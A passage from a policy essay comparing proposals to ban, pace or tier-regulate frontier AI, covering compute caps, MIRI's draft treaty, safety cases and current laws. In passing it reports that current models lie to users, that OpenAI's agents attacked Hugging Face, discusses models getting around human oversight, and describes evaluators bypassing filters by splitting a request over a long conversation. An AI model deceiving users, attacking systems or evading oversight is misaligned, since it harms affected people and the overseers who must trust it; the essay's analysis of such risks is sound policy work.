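Some people in the industry agree with him. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer who thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but said "a more measured approach is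 necessary".

In early November both versions were still in committee, the Senate's in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House's in Oversight and Government Reform. They will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be friendlier, because Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the midterm elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants her party to prioritize a pause and a ban from the first day. But 56 votes are fewer than the 60 the Senate usually needs to end debate, and neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues also find it unclear what Democrats intend to do about AI.

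### A ban until two conditions are met

Tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Both conditions are required, so the ban would remain if scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public still objected to the loss of jobs or the concentration of power.

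The signatories don't say who would decide whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. A government that wanted to turn the Statement into law would have to choose whose consensus matters, how much public support counts as strong, and whether people in other countries get a say. The ban could last a few years or forever, depending on those choices.

Opponents can also ask how scientists would ever reach a consensus about superintelligence without building something close to it. Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer in their conditions for ending a halt. They suggest waiting until the field of alignment research has spent years successfully solving related problems and there is agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Researchers could build much of that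 track record on existing models, but people disagree about the danger because they disagree about whether such lessons would carry over to something far more capable.

Advocates of the halt expect that it could last decades. A five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk, but nobody knows how hard the problem is, and leaders who planned for a long halt could still end it early.

### MIRI's draft agreement, clause by clause

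The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team is the most detailed plan for enforcing a halt through limits on computation and research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts many of the same ideas into treaty language. Its drafters stress that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

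Article I of the treaty forbids every party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to allow anyone within its borders to do so. Because nobody can tell when further progress would produce it, parties must also prevent activities that materially advance toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If someone trains a model above the treaty's limits without authorisation, the parties will presume that the aim was superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

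Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so developers could not keep training today's models with large amounts of computation. A final text would need to specify whether several smaller runs on the same model count together toward the limit.

A state must report each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, and provide all the training code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to the data. The run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend this deadline. The agency may ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.

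Article V measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the state has declared to the agency. States would have 120 days to find and move these clusters.

A limit of 16 H100s is plausible because so few chips would take very long to train a frontier model. Each performs up to 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At full speed they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24, and a thousand years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. A hobbyist or a small laboratory could therefore keep a cluster of this size without posing much of a threat, provided that training methods didn't improve much.

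But algorithms do improve, which is why the agreement restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3^6 = 729 in six years. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then do what takes more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, and the cap would no longer serve its purpose. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate. A different approach to AI might need very little computation.

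The agreement would therefore forbid research that advances toward superintelligence or that would make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the limits narrow and think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. For training runs that need approval, inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list.

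The two texts divide power differently. Scher and colleagues would start with an Executive Council of only the United States and China, which could admit others later. The draft treaty has a council of 15 states, with the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote and no veto, so smaller states could outvote the United States and China. This might make the treaty more attractive to smaller states but less attractive to the two countries it needs most. The agency's head could change the training limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This partly answers the objection that fixed rules go out of date.

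Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or under pressure from sanctions. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. If a state or group worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft treaty doesn't specify how, but a note to it puts a superintelligence built by a non-member on the same level as a mass thermonuclear exchange and states that it "must be treated accordingly". That appears to allow military force. Supporters have to accept this possibility, because the ban would restrain only cautious states if nobody were willing to enforce it against a determined one.

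The agreement would let people keep using existing models and would allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Under the treaty, two thirds of the council could exempt medical technology, safety evaluations and other work that the agency's head considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would still give up some benefits of more capable AI.

They also warned in 2025 that delay would weaken the plan, which mainly controls training. Once developers have a system that can do much of AI research itself, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more intrusive inspections. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, but this relied partly on models still to come, so it doesn't prove that developers already have such a system. Still, the announcement suggests that a government taking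 up the agreement in 2027 would need to check whether existing models were still safe to leave in use.

### Where to set the cap

Other proposals set the cap on training much higher. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues put it at 10^25 FLOP in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), while Aguirre and Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, put it at 10^27. The table lists the main thresholds by size, including the lower tiers at which monitoring begins. The last column divides Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, by each threshold.

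| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposal | What happens above this level | Grok 4 estimate ÷ threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run | 50,000 |
| 10^22 | Draft treaty | States report the run in advance, and the agency may monitor it | 50,000 |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty | Ban on post-training | 5,000 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues; draft treaty | Ban on training | 500 |
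| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban on training | 50 |
| 10^25 | Sanders and Casar (House bill) | Pause until a new department has made safety rules | 50 |
| 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre | Ban on training | 0.5 |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 500 times below the Grok 4 estimate, so it would ban training runs much smaller than those at the frontier. Nobody could legally train a new model even on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

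A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow a training run twice as large as Grok 4's. Companies would find it easier to accept, but it would protect people only if the danger begins well above the level of mid-2025. It would also quickly become less restrictive if research continued. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the cap could after two years achieve what would take 9 × 10^27 FLOP today. Aguirre adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed of any one system, roughly that of 100,000 H100s running at full speed. This would restrain a system that gains its abilities from heavy computation during use.

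### Can a law define superintelligence?

Critics object that lawmakers can't define something that doesn't exist yet. Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. An early summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That wording might have included systems only as good as people, and perhaps some already on sale. The later version covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, but it doesn't specify which humans, which domains or by how much. Such gaps are serious in a criminal law because American courts can strike one down if it is too vague to tell people what it forbids.

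A definition based on capability also applies too late, because officials could confirm that a system was superintelligent only by testing it after somebody had built it. The ban on precursor characteristics is meant to catch such systems earlier, but it may be too broad. Current models already lie to users, so a ban on any system able to deceive humans could cover ordinary chatbots.

Supporters reply that the law can limit things inspectors can measure, such as training compute and chips. Arms control has long worked this way. Neither the 1991 START treaty nor the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had to define military superiority. START limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers, and the Washington treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name.

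This answer works well for training runs, though it is imprecise. A cap on computation also stops harmless large models, which is why the treaty needs exemptions, and it doesn't stop a dangerous model that somebody trains below the cap with a better method. The answer works much less well for research, because somebody would still have to decide whether a particular experiment or mathematical result advances toward superintelligence, and that can't be measured in FLOP. A list of approved methods helps with the training that inspectors monitor, but a researcher can work out a new method before training anything.

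### Would a halt store up chips for a later leap?

One objection to a halt is that it could make the eventual danger worse. Suppose governments stop large training runs for five years while factories keep making chips, and the world's stock of computing power doubles every year. When the halt ends, developers have 2^5 = 32 times as much computing power as at the start. Capabilities that would have grown over several years could then arrive in one jump, with little time to test each step.

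Supporters can answer by proposing a cap on the stock of chips as well as on training, so that unused chips don't accumulate and make a leap in AI capabilities possible. Limits on research serve the same purpose, since five years of unused discoveries could also cause a leap.

MIRI's agreement stops short of dismantling AI chips. It relies on tracking them and monitoring their use, and Scher and colleagues deliberately let existing chips keep running so that people can use current AI. They recognise the risk of breakout, a rapid or secret move past an agreed limit before others can respond. A monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their top speed would perform about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If its government expelled the inspectors, the centre could pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in under six hours and match the estimate for Grok 4's training compute in about four months. If states instead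 dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a government might need a decade or more to rebuild.

Governments could also raise the cap in small steps when a halt ends, so that no developer used the whole stock of chips at once. That works only while the agreement holds. If it collapsed, each state would have a strong reason to use all its chips immediately. A permanent ban carries the same risk. A smaller stock would make such a collapse less dangerous but leave less computing power for the existing AI that Scher and colleagues want people to keep.

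## The case for rules that tighten with risk and can be checked

A cap on computation stops harmless large models as well as dangerous ones, while a company's safety framework stops only what the company decides to stop. Supporters of graduated rules think officials can do better than both by identifying dangerous models and having someone other than the developer confirm the finding. Amodei, now the best-known advocate of such a law, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and a law can set requirements for all of these.

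### Why grade the rules

Most AI models couldn't help anyone build a weapon or shut down a power grid, so inspecting all of them would waste money and leave inspectors less time for those that could. OpenAI made this point in 2023, when it proposed international inspections for the most capable systems but no licences or audits for companies and open-source projects well below that level.

Graduated rules also keep useful systems available. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Under graduated rules, a failed test delays one model while people keep using the others.

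Outside checks can also help careful developers. A company that has spent months improving its security can prove it, so its rivals no longer have to assume its security is poor. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complain that they make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In the toy game from the first section, two developers could stay careful year after year only if each could see what the other had done.

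A government that wants to slow or stop a dangerous model needs staff, tests, access and legal powers, and it can't assemble these in the week it discovers the danger. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic had to disable both, as Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the worldwide outage at 18 days. Export controls restrict who may use a product, so they are a poor way to make a developer fix a fault while its customers keep using the product.

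In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects that it has kept its criteria secret. She contrasts a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits and accountability, with discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. Her model is the export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified.

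Someone who doubts that the danger is near can still support some of this preparation. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI argue that too much regulation could sacrifice AI's benefits and too little could be disastrous. Their essay *Radical Optionality* therefore recommends measures that place little burden on innovators and leave governments better able to act later, such as powers to gather information, secure channels for sharing it, and protection for employees who report dangers.

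### The six parts, and one model's way through them

A graduated regime needs tiers, triggers, duties, required evidence, a checker and consequences. The table shows a hypothetical regime with five tiers. Real proposals set the boundaries between tiers differently.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Less than 10^25 FLOP and no listed dangerous capability | None |
| 1 | At least 10^25 FLOP | Report the training run, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
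| 2 | At least 10^26 FLOP | Protect the weights, and admit outside testers before internal use and before release |
| 3 | Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or the ability to do most AI research unaided | Get a safety case approved before further training, internal use or release |
| 4 | The ability to defeat every control that evaluators have tried | Stop training and using the model until better controls exist |

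Tiers sort models by how much harm they could do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, borrows the idea from the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs. Federal agencies would publish a similar scale for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal bases everything else on this scale because, without agreed levels, regulators can't set requirements and examiners can't enforce them.

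Triggers are the measurements that put a model in a tier. Suppose a developer that earns $2 billion a year plans to train a hypothetical model, Heron, on 60,000 chips for 116 days, or about 10^7 seconds, with each chip sustaining 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The total training compute is 60,000 × 5 × 10^14 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so Heron is in tier 2 before training starts. Halfway through training, testers find that an early version can guide a trained biologist through making a known pathogen. This finding moves Heron to tier 3, which a model can't reach through training compute alone.

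A regime therefore needs capability triggers as well as compute triggers. It can start from the capability triggers in developers' own frameworks, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy it first studied, in 2024, used them. Regulating only how people use models, as some critics propose, would miss a danger that arises inside the developer before anyone outside has used the model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious objections to regulating either models or their use, and warns that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, often more so.

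The developer has specific duties at each tier. As a tier 2 model, Heron needed strong protection for its weights, because a thief who copied them could remove any safeguard. In tier 3 the developer also has to stop at the halfway point and show that it can safely continue. Heron might become more dangerous if the developer trains it further or lets staff use it to work on the next model.

Required evidence is what the developer must submit, which for Heron is a safety case. Its main claim might be that Heron will not give substantial help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. Three smaller claims support it: filters catch nearly all such requests, outsiders can't steal the weights, and staff can't switch the filters off without a second person's approval. Each needs its own evidence. To support a claim that fewer than one weapons request in 1,000 gets through, evaluators would need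 about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. A filter that lets through one request in 1,000 on average would pass this test only about 5% of the time, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. The result holds only if the attempts resemble those of real attackers.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". A case that covers 300 vetted employees on a closed network doesn't cover millions of customers, so Heron will need a new case before release.

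The checker confirms the evidence. An inspector can compare Heron's declared computation with the data centre's records, and independent biologists can repeat the tests. But a firm that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal would address this "evaluator shopping" by setting up a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The checker also needs good tools. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the capacity to check AI is growing more slowly than AI's capabilities, and calls for public, standardised tests. Taylor set up the federal testing centre that became CAISI and now runs an AI company.

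The agency's response depends on what the checker finds. Suppose evaluators get past Heron's filters in 12 of 400 attempts by splitting a request over a long conversation. That 3% failure rate is 30 times the one in 1,000 that the developer claimed. The agency lets vetted staff keep using Heron, blocks its release and gives the developer 60 days to fix the filters. If the developer misses the deadline, it pays a fine. If it hid the result, its executives could face prosecution.

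The consequences must also include a way for models to move down a tier, or developers will fight every move up. Better filters don't move Heron down, because it is safe only while they work. The developer could instead remove the knowledge itself by retraining Heron without the relevant biology papers. Evaluators would then repeat the tests and try to restore the knowledge with a little extra training. If Heron still showed no sign of the knowledge, it would return to tier 2. The compute trigger would keep it out of tier 1, because the number of operations used to train it can't fall. The agency would therefore need the power to exempt models that have proved harmless, or to raise the threshold for all models.

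### What the law already requires

The European Union has the most complete regime in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models because of their capabilities or reach. Heron's training compute is 30 times that threshold. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross it, then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer could argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite its size. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, so the Commission can also lift the stricter obligations.

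Most of the evidence still comes from the developer, which runs the tests and writes the documentation. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the developer doesn't need an official's approval before training or releasing Heron.

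LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the legal definition of a serious incident suits finished AI systems better than the models behind them, and may exclude incidents without physical damage. The Commission, which is the only enforcer of these rules, partly fills this gap in its guidelines by including serious cybersecurity breaches.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on developers' own statements. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Heron's developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when it released Heron, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have to send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees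 who report dangers, and the state could penalize the developer up to $1 million for a false or misleading statement, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check whether the statements are true. In September 2026 California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports.

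New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses much the same approach but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will still write their own frameworks and risk assessments, but the office will have staff whose job is to read them critically. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking by requiring annual audits from 2028. Until then, its rules also rely on what developers declare. The audits will verify more if auditors can test models and inspect logs rather than only compare company documents.

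All of these laws focus more on models that customers use than on models that only employees use. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets the Californian and European rules, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use in some cases, but only for risks from a model getting around human oversight. If Heron stayed inside the company and helped design its successor, much of this framework might never apply to it.

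The fines are also small compared with the money at stake. Suppose that holding Heron back for a month would cost its developer $50 million. A Californian penalty of $1 million would not deter it from breaking a rule to avoid the delay, even if detection were certain. The European maximum for a company with $2 billion in turnover is about $60 million, which deters only if the chance of detection is above 50/60, or 83%. A power to block the model works better because it removes the gain from breaking the rule.

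### Proposals that go further

Several recent proposals would add that power, and most would use it before release. Anthropic supported the state laws but argued in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Its legislative proposal that month called for mandatory testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and officials would review the thresholds at least once a year, gradually basing them on capability instead of computation.

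By September Amodei had concluded that testing was not enough and that capabilities had to grow more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that safety work needs time to catch up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he gave two reasons: AI was becoming better at building AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators continuing access to verify its safety practices, report incidents and assess how well its models and training were aligned. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states where they could, while recognising that compliance is hard to verify.

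A developer can take the first step alone, and Anthropic did. The second requires rival developers to agree, and the third requires rival states to agree. Martin and Kelly (2026) are optimistic about the third. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the toy game, this holds only when each side thinks haste is dangerous enough to itself and expects the other to show restraint.

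In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American law. Developers would assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessors to help improve the next one, and they could not train or deploy more capable models unless their safeguards met a matching standard. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the responsible agency could extend the wait, that states could set stricter rules in many areas, and that a company would still be liable for negligence even if it followed the AI rules.

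Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. A simple calculation shows how it would work. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model, and each model lets it build the following one in 70% of the time. Ten generations then take

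180 × (1 − 0.7^10) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 583 days,

and the tenth takes only about a week. However many more follow, the total never reaches 600 days. Now add a wait between each model and the start of work on the next.

| Wait between generations | Time for ten generations |
| --- | --- |
| None | 583 days |
| 14 days (Anthropic's voluntary trial) | 709 days |
| 60 days | 1,123 days |
| 90 days | 1,393 days |

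The wait matters little at first, but later it limits how often new generations can arrive. The table overstates the delay somewhat, since researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. The rule also needs a test of which models count as much more capable, or a developer could release many small improvements and never wait.

In September, employees of AI companies made a broader request in their "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asks governments to pace frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues respond in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how far automation would speed up AI or cause severe risks. They propose that officials decide in advance which levels of automation are likely to be dangerous.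 If a developer passed one of these levels, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but warn that their version will be impossible without preparation now.

That preparation depends on knowing how much research AI does. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require developers to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on automated research and how people oversee it. They would have to report any material change within four business days, the deadline American companies already meet for many kinds of important news to investors. Anthropic's call in June for a verifiable option to pause has a similar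 purpose. Having the option doesn't commit anyone to pausing, but it requires working out beforehand how each developer could confirm that the others had stopped.

OpenAI has concentrated on what a developer should prove before training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It calls full safety cases a "north star" because the way new capabilities emerge makes it hard to build an argument as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied safety cases to development as well as release.

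OpenAI's guidelines set specific requirements for training runs, according to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case for a run must cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Another employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a flaw that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every run that relies on that case.

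OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is close to what tier 3 demands of Heron, except that tier 3 also requires an outside checker. Auditors would get enough access to test the safety cases, but the people with a veto work for OpenAI. A law could keep the procedure and give one more veto to someone outside the company.

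OpenAI's November statement also proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, and letting developers pass each new capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. It suggests perplexity as the main measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open how the rules would be enforced, and that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

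President Trump opposes binding AI rules, so the stronger proposals will probably have to wait or attract enough votes to override his veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an override would be hard without weakening the rules until they did little. He sees more hope for individual measures with bipartisan support, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and better security for model weights. These would give the government some of the information a graduated regime needs, but no power to block a model.

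### Do tiers license the race?

Prohibitionists object that graduated duties show developers how to keep building more powerful models. Casar answered Amodei's five principles within hours: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori, who works for ControlAI, had criticised Anthropic's June proposals because they did not restrict development worldwide. On this view, a government that tests models before release still lets a company build a dangerous model first, and government approval then makes the next, larger model easier to finance.

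The objection is strong against rules that begin at release but weaker against the November principles, which cover training and internal use. Those principles would still bind only developers subject to American law. Amodei wants tighter export controls to hold China back while American companies slow down, but prohibitionists can fairly reply that this gains time without ending the race.

Much depends on who has the burden of proof. If an agency must show that Heron's successor poses an unacceptable risk, the developer can go ahead whenever the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be with a new kind of system. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it can't go ahead on unclear evidence. OpenAI's statement puts the burden on the developer but names no enforcer. Amodei's principles name one and divide the burden. Officials could block a model because it poses an unacceptable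 risk or its safeguards fall short of the standard for its capabilities.

With the burden of proof on the developer, the top tier would work like the prohibitionists' conditional ban, at least until companies wore officials down with repeated applications. Supporters of graduated rules can reduce that risk by writing the top tier into the statute, so that only Congress could lift its restrictions.

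### Do tiers freeze bad measures into law?

Defenders of self-governance fear that a law will lock in today's mistakes. A writer for Lawfare objects that many state and federal bills treat AI as a static technology, and that their definitions may not fit future models. Anthropic dropped a testing interval and a safety margin from its own policy, which supports the point.

A statute can leave such details to an agency, as the EU has done with its compute threshold, which the Commission can amend without a new Act. But an agency with this power could also change the rules quickly for bad reasons. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, argues that one licensing body could not cover AI's whole range of risks and would face pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He also rejects laissez-faire and would have private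 organisations do much of the work of verifying developers' safety claims, so he objects mainly to licensing. A regime could use private checkers for tiers 1 and 2 and reserve the power to refuse approval for tier 3 and above, where a mistake would do the most harm.

Critics also worry about competition. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that some who responded to Amodei's September essay asked whether tighter rules would give established companies more influence over standards. California's revenue threshold spares small developers the heaviest duties, but it doesn't stop large ones from shaping the tests, so ARI insists that developers should contribute expertise but not set the standards alone.

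A law can also demand evidence before anyone knows how to produce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for this. The institute argues that the duties in the blueprint depend on earlier steps that it leaves out. For example, auditors can't compare two developers' risk reports until both use the same tests. If Congress required audits next year without funding that groundwork, developers would pay for certificates that meant little. Illinois has left more time, since its first audits are not due until 2028, but someone still has to write the standards before then.

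## How well the danger can be judged and measured in time

Supporters of a ban, of graduated rules and of self-governance would argue much less about auditors and licences if they agreed on how likely a loss of control is and how soon it could happen. Someone who is nearly certain that a superintelligence would escape human control will see little point in graduated rules, while a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand will think a ban gives up a great deal to avoid a small risk. Better tests might narrow the disagreement, but current tests are less reliable than many proposed rules require.

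### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, assuming somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every task. That year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. Amodei has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

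Scher and colleagues want a halt, so they had a reason to pick high figures. Most respondents to the survey they cite gave less than 10%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 0.38%.

These people were answering different questions. The survey question assumed very capable AI would exist, while the tournament had a deadline and allowed for the possibility that nobody builds such AI by then. "Catastrophic" can include disasters that most people survive, and AI could cause extinction through misuse without anyone losing control of it. The estimates also can't be checked against past superintelligences, because there are none, so they mostly show how convincing each person finds the arguments, and their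 decimal places mean very little.

### How soon it could happen

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, shortened its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

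FRI's experts give much later dates for a broader milestone. In April and May 2026, FRI asked them about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

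The different questions explain part of the gap of more than 20 years. AI could replace the researchers at one company well before it outperforms good lawyers and teachers. But AI Futures expects the first milestone to lead quickly to the second. In its original scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

Neither group's forecasts have been fully accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

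The AI Futures forecasters changed their minds in November largely because of METR's study of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to internal company data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that, if this is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as they had projected in their scenario for five months later. METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

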